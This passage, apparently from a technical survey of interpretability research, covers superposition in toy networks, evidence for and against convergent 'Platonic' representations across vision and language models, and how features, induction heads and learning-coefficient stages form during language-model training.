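with fewer hidden neurons than features. The column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. If only feature $i$ is active, with value 1, the loss is

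$$I_i\left(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\right)^2+\sum_{j\ne i}I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first term rewards the network for representing the feature. The second is interference, the false signals that the active feature causes in the others. In a linear network, any overlap between directions causes interference, and storing more features than dimensions never pays. With ReLU, a negative inner product does no harm as long as one feature is active at a time.

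For example, three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. These are the values before and after the final ReLU, with zero bias:

| Features | Before ReLU | Restored features |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

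A feature that is active alone can be recovered perfectly, but when all three are equally active, they cancel and the information is lost. Sparsity determines how often features are active together. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, only 5% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57%.

### Polygons and jumps

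Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance with two hidden neurons. When all the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden neurons. To measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself, they defined

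$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. The values clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular arrangement:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

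A layer usually contained many small arrangements of features in perpendicular subspaces, so features in different arrangements did not interfere. Arranging the features resembles the Thomson problem in physics, the problem of finding how electrons on a sphere spread out when they repel one another.

The regularity depends on the symmetry of the artificial data, in which all features are interchangeable. When one of five features arranged in a pentagon became rarer, the other four moved toward it. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement switched to two pairs of opposite features, with the rare feature left out. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of the geometry was specific to their toy model.

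These directions have no connection to single neurons, because the hidden layer is linear and can rotate freely. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to it, features that were often active got neurons of their own, while sparser features shared neurons.

During training, features jumped between arrangements. In a run that ended with all features in opposite pairs, individual values of $D_i$ stayed constant for a while, then changed abruptly or swapped places, and the loss dropped at the same moments. In another run, with two groups of correlated features, the network first found the linear solution and then rearranged it in several steps. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many such small jumps, but they studied only a few examples and did not derive when a jump occurs.

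### Correlated features and real models

Features in real text are correlated, and interference between them can be helpful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Mediano and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words that occur in internet texts. The networks gave similar directions to words that often occur together, so these words reinforced one another. They used ReLU to suppress false signals. This produced clusters of related words and circular arrangements like those in language models, especially with weight decay.

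A small calculation suggests why weight decay favors this. If two features always occur together and their directions are 60° apart, each adds half its strength to the reading of the other, so the squared length of each direction can shrink to two thirds without weakening the reading. This fits well with Karkada and colleagues' explanation of the circle of months, which also starts from how often words occur together.

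*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established fact". According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes features extracted from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the toy models prompted researchers to search for overlapping features through dictionary learning. This method describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Still, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that many of the resulting features are much more specific than single neurons, and that some causally influence a model's behavior.

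Mechanisms other than superposition produce similar observations. Shi and colleagues describe how random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron even when every feature could have its own, so a neuron with several meanings does not prove superposition. They also cite experiments with sparse autoencoders, the networks that usually learn the dictionary. Autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well on several tests as fully trained ones.

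The effect of model size provides indirect support. In one regime of the toy model, loss is inversely proportional to layer width. Measurements on language models are consistent with this, although the mechanism remains uncertain. Garg and colleagues, as reported by Shi and colleagues, proved that a width of about $k^2\log d$ is enough for a single linear map to read out any $k$ active features among $d$ possible ones. The number of possible features can therefore be exponentially large in the width, provided that few are active at once.

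Some concepts need more than one direction. Shi and colleagues cite language-model representations that span several dimensions or follow curves, such as those of months and years. Researchers do not yet know how common these are compared with single directions.

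## Do separately trained networks form the same representation?

Many language models arrange the months in a circle, but two networks can share one such structure and differ in most others. The boldest claim about representations as a whole comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". On their view, this is true even of a network that has seen only images and one that has read only text. (In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of real things. Images and captions are the shadows here.)

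Huh and colleagues ran their main test on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. A vision model processed the images, and a language model processed the captions. For each image, they listed the ten other images with the most similar activations. They made the same kind of list for its caption, then counted the image-caption pairs that appeared in both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbor score is the average share of pairs in common. They computed it for every pairing of a vision-model layer with a language-model layer and kept the highest value.

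Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores, up to about 0.16. At that score, 1.6 out of ten neighbors are shared on average, compared with 0.1 out of ten by chance. The paper leaves open whether this means strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences. Among 78 vision models compared with one another, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

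They proposed three causes. The first is task generality. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer are left for a network that can do many things. The second is capacity, since a larger network can get closer to the best representation, if there is a single best one. The third is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions, which they expect to be stronger in larger networks.

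In an idealized model, the convergence is exact. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. In the best solution, the inner product of the representations of $a$ and $b$ is, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together. If every event has exactly one image and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for images and text, and so are the similarity matrices. Karkada and colleagues' account of word embeddings also starts from co-occurrence. But real images and captions do not correspond one to one. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph can show that someone believes in freedom of speech. More detailed captions did give higher scores, as one would expect.

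### Counting neighbors or comparing whole matrices

The main alternative to counting neighbors is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole similarity matrices. For $n$ inputs and $k$ neighbors, the two measures are

$$\text{neighbor score}=\frac1{nk}\sum_{i=1}^n\left|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)\right|,\qquad\text{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_AK_B)}{\lVert K_A\rVert\,\lVert K_B\rVert}$$

Here $N_A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbors of input $i$ in network A, and $K_A$ is the network's similarity matrix, computed after subtracting the mean activation vector. Both measures stay the same if a network's activations are rotated or all scaled by the same factor.

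They can still disagree about which networks are alike. In each of these three networks, four inputs lie at the corners of a rectangle:

| Network | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1.1) | (−1, 1.1) | (−1, −1.1) | (1, −1.1) |
| B | (1.1, 1) | (−1.1, 1) | (−1.1, −1) | (1.1, −1) |
| C | (1, 10) | (−1, 10) | (−1, −10) | (1, −10) |

The nearest neighbor of input 1 is input 2 in network A but input 4 in network B, and the nearest neighbors of the other inputs differ too. The neighbor score for A and B with $k=1$ is therefore 0, although their similarity matrices are almost the same and their CKA is 0.98. Network C has the same nearest neighbors as A, so their neighbor score is 1, but C's rectangle is so elongated that its CKA with A is only 0.78.

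### How size inflates the scores

Larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are no more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) traced this effect to the models' width and depth in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

Width raises CKA because activations with many dimensions overlap by chance when the number of inputs is limited. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA for randomly paired inputs as

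$$\frac{\sqrt{r_Ar_B}}{n-1}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective numbers of dimensions along which the activations vary. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.05 if both layers have 50 effective dimensions and 0.29 if both have 300. The chance level of the neighbor score is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbors, whatever the width.

Depth can inflate the measured similarity between two networks, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The more pairs researchers compare, the higher the best match tends to be by chance.

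To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions, which destroys any real correspondence with the images, and search for the best layer match again. They repeat this many times, find the threshold $c$ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed, and convert the real score $s$ to

$$\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right)$$

A score that chance could easily produce becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

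Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of test as Huh and colleagues. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbor score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to small distances showed no alignment after calibration. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

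### Structure or geometry?

The neighbor score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) examines which of these two differences matters. It uses a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

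In all 204 pairs, the tree score exceeded chance after calibration. It generally rose with model size, and its rank correlation with the neighbor score was 0.97. You and colleagues then gave a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the networks:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log(d_A/d_B)|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the lengths of the link, relative to the typical large distance in each network, and $\tau$ is the tolerance.

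| Tolerance $\tau$ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbor score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as the tolerance shrinks, so the decline itself means little. By a rough calculation, it is consistent with an average difference in length of a little under 20%. More importantly, the advantage of larger models also shrank for both neighbors and trees. You et al. conclude that structure converges at both scales, but that geometry converges much less.

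However, the tree is a poor test of global structure. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbor, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. The other shared links, which connect separate groups of inputs, were more common than chance in nearly all pairs of models but showed no clear trend with model size.

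Shi and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that global similarity does not grow with size. The threshold $c$ depends on the layers with the most effective dimensions, so it can rise faster than the score. For example, if a small model has a CKA of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, and a large model has a CKA of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.55, calibration gives the small model a score of 0.17 and the large one 0.11. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they used a fixed layer instead of the best match, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families they tested.

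Global convergence therefore remains an open question. Two of the four model families had only three sizes. In another, BLOOMZ, a simpler way of normalizing the activations reversed the trends of both CKA and the neighbor score at middle depth, so even the trend that survives calibration can depend on how the activations are normalized.

### Larger test sets

With only 1,024 images, an image can be a "nearest neighbor" because nothing more similar is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbors among 15 million images and captions. The score for a vision model, DINOv2, and a language model, OpenLLaMA, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of models that process the same kind of data scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In a large collection, a vision model may match a photograph of a car with one of another car in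 the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with a caption about a car of the same make.

The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbors to 1% of the collection. Since ten neighbors are about 1% of 1,024 images, the original test mainly measured agreement on broad categories. Shi and colleagues likewise attribute at least part of the drop to the finer scale of comparison in a larger collection. Each time they doubled the collection, the typical score fell by about a third for vision-language pairs, by 14% for pairs of vision models, and by less than 1% for language models that differed only in their random seed.

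The link between ability and agreement has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models and found that recent models with better reasoning scores no longer followed the earlier trend, though it partly held on benchmarks closer to text prediction. Missing information in the captions explains only part of the gap between vision and language. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gain leveled off at 100 to 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision models.

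The gap also extends beyond fine detail. On the rank order of all distances between images, agreement between vision and language models was 51–58% as high as agreement between two vision models. Within single categories of image, it was 77–85% as high.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer representations?

Adding tasks leaves fewer functions that solve them all, but a network can compute each of those functions with many different hidden geometries. Theiss and colleagues' results show that this remains true in wider networks. The correlation among the 78 vision models cannot settle the question, because the models also differed in size, data and training objective.

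A linear autoencoder is a cleaner test. This network, $\hat x=W_2W_1x$, must reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower hidden layer. The task is very demanding because the hidden layer must preserve as much of the input as it can. All the best solutions preserve the same input directions, but they can stretch them by different amounts.

Shi and colleagues trained many such networks and compared them in pairs. With ordinary gradient descent from random weights, none of the 48 pairs at each sample size met their criteria for agreement on neighbors, distances or CKA. Even when the networks were trained on the exact data distribution instead of a sample, none of 500 pairs met them. With weight decay or small starting weights, pairs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples.

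The task therefore determined what information the hidden layer kept, and the training procedure determined the geometry of the layer's representation. Of the three proposed causes, this result favors simplicity bias, if "simplicity" means a property that training selects for, such as small weights. Noise can also drive this selection, as in Ziyin and Chuang's theorem on perfectly aligned linear networks.

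Nonlinear networks seem to use less of this freedom. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on 250,000 images and compared a linear layer near the output across runs. Weight decay made the distances in this layer more similar, but contrary to the researchers' prediction, all 96 pairs of networks agreed on neighbors even without it. The choice of loss mattered more. Shi and colleagues also trained networks with two contrastive losses that, in an idealized model, lead to the same order of distances. After training on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of networks with different losses disagreed even on neighbors.

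### Shared structure in the data

Separately trained networks can also form similar representations because their data have a common origin. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of artificial languages. Four levels of rules expand a single symbol into each sentence. The two languages in a pair share the upper levels, which stand for meaning, but differ in the lower levels, which stand for words and local syntax.

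They trained a separate transformer on each language and compared the two networks' representations of translated sentences. A sentence and its translation had similar neighbors in the middle layers and much less similar ones near the input and output. The representations were more similar when the languages shared more levels. An optimal algorithm for predicting the next word shows roughly the same pattern across its steps, because it works upward from words to the shared levels and then back down to a word. It must also retain details of its own language for the final prediction, so the match is never perfect.

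The two networks can be similar in this way, with the same sentences close together, even if they represent the same meaning along unrelated directions. When a single network learned both languages, it used the same directions for both only if its training data contained enough sentences that mixed the two languages.

### Which claims the evidence supports

The best-supported claim is that vision and language models agree on broad categories and share more neighbors than expected by chance. Models trained on the same kind of data agree in much finer detail. It is doubtful that language models will keep becoming more similar to vision models as they become more capable, because this trend depends on the benchmark, the size of the test set and the preprocessing. The evidence does not support convergence on a single geometry across kinds of data, but it does not rule out an increase in global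 similarity.

A higher similarity score would not be enough to establish the claim about reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, compare the claim with an old problem in the philosophy of mind. If an internal state responds to dogs and also to horses in poor light, the correlation alone does not determine whether the state represents dogs, or dogs and badly lit horses. A high similarity score between two networks that share this response would not settle the question. Landau and Keren argue that settling it also requires finding out how the rest of the network uses the state and how the state contributes to success or failure at a task.

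## What has been observed forming while language models train?

Researchers need copies of a language model from different points in training to see how its representations form. Pythia, a family of open models, includes 154 such checkpoints per model, from the random starting weights to step 143,000. These let researchers test whether real models also learn strong, simple statistics first and add features one after another, as the theories of stepwise learning predict.

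### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". The same rule works for any two tokens (words or pieces of words), so the head does not depend on a memorized table of word pairs. It needs the help of a head in an earlier layer:

1. A previous-token head copies to each position some information about the token before it. The position of "sat" now also carries "cat".
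2. At the second "cat", the induction head looks for a position that carries "cat" as its previous token. It finds "sat" and raises its probability.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much a model benefits from context by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference stayed below 0.15 for about the first 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4, where it remained. (A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability.)

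Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss briefly fell more steeply, leaving a visible bump in the curve. The models improved mainly on repeated text, but the rule that helped them there also caused some new errors. For example, in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

One-layer models had neither induction heads nor the sudden improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could combine a token with the one before it, one-layer models also improved suddenly, and deeper models did so earlier. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from context. The evidence for large models is weaker because the researchers did not remove induction heads from them and had only about 15 checkpoints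 per model. Large models may have learned to combine layers in general when they suddenly improved, with induction heads as one of several results.

Induction heads may form abruptly because the mechanism has two parts. An induction head is of little use without a previous-token head to supply its information, so its gradient is weak at first, much as each layer of a small two-layer linear network learns slowly while the other is weak. Longer contexts delay induction heads, according to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). In earlier experiments, learning from context depended on "bursty" data, in which a word that has occurred once is likely to recur soon.

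### Word frequencies and word pairs come first

Before language models can use repetition, they learn how common each word is and which words tend to follow which. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models' predictions with simple word statistics. At first, the models' probabilities came to depend strongly on each word's overall frequency. At the peak of this phase, simple statistics explained 86–98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. The influence of word frequency then fell, while that of five-word sequences rose. The order was the same across architectures, datasets and model sizes, although the shift was weaker in small models.

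A transformer trained on an artificial language went through a similar sequence in *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026). At first it relied on statistics of two or three neighboring tokens, using only its first layers. Later, its middle layers came to encode the deepest level of the language's hidden structure, and the second half of the network refined the prediction.

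This order fits the theory fairly well. Simplified networks learn averages and low-order correlations before anything that depends on combinations of inputs. Word frequencies are the average of the targets, and word-pair statistics are direct correlations between an input token and the next one. The neural quadratic forms of Ziyin and colleagues also suggest that an attention head learns to average before it learns to select, and an induction head has to select. But the agreement concerns only the order. A quantitative test would calculate the strength of each statistic in the training text and use it to predict the step at which the model learns that statistic.

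### One dictionary for many checkpoints

If researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint, they get separate dictionaries of features, and it is hard to tell which entries correspond. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one list of features for all the checkpoints. For a token $x$ with activations $a^c(x)$ at checkpoint $c$, it computes

$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_cW_{\text{enc}}^c\,a^c(x)+b\Big),\qquad \hat a^c(x)=W_{\text{dec}}^c\,f(x)+b^c$$

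The feature activations $f(x)$ are the same for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^c$, with one column per feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes active features in proportion to the length of their columns, so a feature that doesn't help reconstruction at some checkpoint gets a column close to zero there. The length of a column measures how strong the feature is at that checkpoint, and its direction is the feature's direction in activation space.

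Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using 32 checkpoints of each. They found two main groups of features. Some were present in the randomly initialized network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times.

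Feature directions also changed most around step 1,000. A typical feature's direction before this point was nearly perpendicular to its direction afterwards. From then on, features rotated slowly, and most of those that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. The timing is approximate because the neighboring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000.

The loss had already fallen a long way before step 1,000. Ge and colleagues found that both models quickly learned the approximate frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and that the loss approached the lowest value possible with these statistics alone. They therefore divide training into a statistical phase followed by a feature-learning phase. Hidden layers may not need new features in the statistical phase, because even a transformer without attention layers can learn which token tends to follow which.

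Superposition changed at about the same time. Ge and colleagues added up the share of a dimension that each feature has to itself, the measure Elhage and colleagues used for toy models. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues suggest that the original features were compressed to make room for new ones.

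In the larger model, previous-token features appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000 and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The two-part mechanism requires this order. However, Pythia processes about two million tokens per step, so most induction features appeared after 20 billion tokens, much later than when Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. The two studies used different models and measured different things. A head can begin to copy repeated text long before the middle layer has a separate feature for each kind of repetition.

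Ge and colleagues also had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity explains about a tenth of the variance in timing.

### Features that come and go while accuracy stays the same

A feature can be present in a model without affecting its answers. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured how much each feature contributes to a task. In their main task, the model has to prefer the verb form that agrees with the subject. The indirect effect of a feature is the change in this preference when the feature is set to zero, which they estimated from gradients. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the sum over the checkpoints compared:

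$$\text{share at checkpoint }c=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}$$

In Pythia-1B, accuracy on the task rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion tokens, or about step 2,000, and then stayed stable. These are some of the features they found:

| Feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
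| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for grammatical categories replaced detectors for particular word pieces, and much of this happened after accuracy had leveled off. The feature for "man" lost its role and later regained it. A share near zero means only that the feature hardly affected this task at that checkpoint, and the feature may still have been present.

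BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, showed a similar shift across languages. After training on 6 billion tokens, it had a detector for main verbs that responded only to English. Between 55 and 341 billion tokens, its accuracy on number agreement barely changed, but the most important features for different languages overlapped much more. The overlap was greatest among languages written in Latin script and smaller for Hindi and Arabic, which have more complex agreement rules.

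*Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) examines how many dimensions the activations occupy near each token. In Pythia and Apertus, another open model, the links between this number and the linguistic properties of the text formed relatively early in training and then persisted.

### Measuring how much freedom the weights have

Crosscoders find features in the activations. The local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, instead describes the loss around the current weights. It measures how quickly the volume $V$ of nearby weight settings shrinks as we demand a loss closer to the minimum:

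$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac1\epsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the permitted increase in loss, $\lambda$ is the coefficient, and $m$ is a whole number that is usually 1 in simple cases. If the data determine both weights of a two-weight model, the permitted settings form a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. In the one-neuron network $y=awx$ with target $y=x$, they form a strip around the curve $aw=1$ whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. Making $\epsilon$ a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold. A low coefficient therefore means that the solution is degenerate, with many ways to change the weights with little or no increase in loss.

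The strip exists because of the scaling symmetry, and other continuous symmetries lower the coefficient in the same way. Finite ones, such as permutations, leave it unchanged, because they only produce separate copies of a solution. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, calculated the effect for the query and key matrices of an attention head, with all other weights fixed. If both matrices have $d$ rows and $k$ columns and their product needs the full rank $k$,

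$$\lambda=\frac{2dk-k^2}{2}$$

Without the symmetry it would be $dk$. For $d=512$ and $k=64$, the symmetry lowers the coefficient from 32,768 to 30,720, or by about 6%.

A simpler solution can lower the coefficient much more. If the product needs only rank 8 and the head does not use its other columns, the loss rises quadratically along 8,128 directions instead of 61,440. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) reports that the coefficients of ReLU networks are much lower than the scaling symmetry alone would imply. *From Global to Local* (2025) distinguishes symmetries that exist for all weight settings from freedom to change the weights that exists only in some regions or for some data. For example, a neuron's incoming weights can change without affecting the output only while its outgoing weights are zero.

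The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, does not change along a continuous symmetry orbit. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) presents this invariance as an advantage over older measures of flatness, which rescaling a ReLU network can distort. Because of the same invariance, $\lambda$ cannot be used to tell which of the many possible hidden geometries a network has. For example, a neuron can dominate the similarity matrix or contribute little to it without affecting $\lambda$.

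### Dividing training into stages

In practice, researchers estimate the coefficient by letting the weights wander near a checkpoint, with noise and a pull back toward it, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, did this throughout the training of a small language model with two attention layers and about three million parameters. They placed a boundary between stages wherever the estimate briefly leveled off, then looked for other changes in the model:

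| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use word positions and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads started to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and predictions began to benefit from context |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to exchange information in the second stage, before the model's outputs showed any sign of induction. Runs with other random initializations went through similar stages.

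The method is based on an idea from Bayesian statistics, in which the preferred solution for $n$ examples has the lowest value of roughly $nL+\lambda\ln n$. Suppose one solution has a loss $L$ of 0.11 and a coefficient $\lambda$ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 20. The first, simpler solution is preferred up to about 9,100 examples, and the more accurate one is preferred after that. SGD is not Bayesian inference, and adding training steps is not the same as adding examples. Hoogland and colleagues treat the comparison as an analogy. They also apply the estimate to checkpoints that are not at a minimum, where the coefficient has no strict definition.

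The coefficient fell in the third stage of the language model's training, whereas in the usual theory of stepwise learning a network only becomes more complex. The coefficient also fell late in the training of a second transformer, which learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. In that model, many weights of the normalization layers shrank to zero, so the output no longer depended on many other weights. This resembles the loss of neurons and modes under weight decay and noise, but the cause of the drop in the language model is unclear.

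### The same measurement in larger models

Researchers have since applied the coefficient and related measures to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) questions whether the standard estimate works at this size. In Pythia-1B, the usual settings moved each weight by several times its size and changed the model's predictions, so the result did not describe the neighborhood of the checkpoint. Pulling the weights back toward the checkpoint strongly enough to prevent this produced an estimate that reflected almost nothing of the loss.

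Ji and colleagues restricted the weights to a region in which the predictions stay the same. They measured all 144 of the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers at all 154 checkpoints, and compared the results with the parts of the model that match brackets. A component's effect on this task tended to change when the curvature of the loss around its weights changed, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this agreement came from a trend shared across the whole model, so curvature is a weak guide to which component is learning the task.

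### Detecting structure before it is visible

Can a measurement reveal that a feature is forming before the model's behavior changes? Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked at the gradients of the loss with respect to the activations. They trained linear probes for 12 concepts, such as parts of speech, and calculated what fraction $\pi$ of the gradients' squared length lies in the $k$ directions that a probe uses, out of $d$. Their measure of engagement is

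$$\log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

For example, 10 of 1,000 directions would contain 1% of the squared length by chance. If they contain 4%, the engagement is 2. Wang and colleagues then subtract the engagement of a probe trained on random word labels and call the result Concept Energy.

Across 19 checkpoints, the first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B. The loss is therefore often most sensitive to a concept's directions before the concept becomes much easier to read out. Some concepts had several peaks, even when probe accuracy rose only once, and choosing the first peak favors the hypothesis that peaks come before the improvement. Recognizing a peak also requires later checkpoints, so the method describes past training better than it predicts later training.

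Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal that researchers could follow during training, without labels. It comes from a probe that tries to describe the activations as several bell-shaped clusters but does not influence the network. At first, all cluster centers lie at the mean activation, a symmetric state like that of identical neurons. Suppose two centers move apart by $\delta$ in opposite directions, along a direction in which the activations have variance $\sigma^2$. For small $\delta$, the average log-likelihood changes by

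$$\frac{\beta\delta^2}{2}\left(\beta\sigma^2-1\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the inverse of the clusters' variance. Separation therefore pays once $\beta$ exceeds $\beta_c=1/\sigma_{\max}^2$, with $\sigma_{\max}^2$ the largest variance in any direction. The ratio $\beta/\beta_c$ is the proposed signal.

Yang tested it on grokking in transformers that learn modular addition. These are averages over three runs with $p=97$ and 30% of the table for training:

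| Weight decay | Ratio passes 1 at step | Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps at step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37 | 8,900 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 38,150 |
| 0 | 36 | Not within 50,000 |

In the runs that never generalized, the ratio passed 1 just as early as in the successful runs, and it ended higher. At best, the signal shows that clusters can form. To predict when they will form, Yang needs a formula fitted to the delays at different weight decays in the same task.

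Yang trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of a fully trained Pythia-160M, so the test followed the autoencoders' training rather than the language model's. Yang scored each feature by how consistently it responded to one part of speech. Features in the top tenth after 5% of the autoencoder's training averaged 0.82 at the end, compared with 0.47 for those in the bottom tenth. The language model's raw activations vary so much in one direction that the ratio is above 1 from the start, and the probe never shows a crossing.

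According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nobody has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition either. After training, researchers have mostly matched its changes to events they already knew about.

### Steps or a smooth curve?

The early order of learning agrees well with the stepwise theories, but sharp steps are harder to find in larger models. Pythia-1B learned bracket matching gradually and only partly. For four types of bracket, its final accuracy was 59.5% at positions where a bracket should close. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often legal there too. Ge and colleagues found both gradual and abrupt features in the same model, and Hoogland and colleagues expect transitions to become more gradual as models grow.

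A smooth loss curve can still consist of many small steps, since steps of different sizes can add up to a power law. Because the loss averages over many tokens, a new skill is visible only if it affects a large share of them, as induction heads did. One way to look for smaller steps is to measure the loss separately on groups of similar examples. Bayazit and colleagues describe a method by Kangaslahti and others that finds hidden transitions this way. However, Ge and colleagues found features that form gradually, which suggests that splitting the loss will not reveal sharp steps in all of the learning.

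## What can be inferred from a representation about what a network computes?

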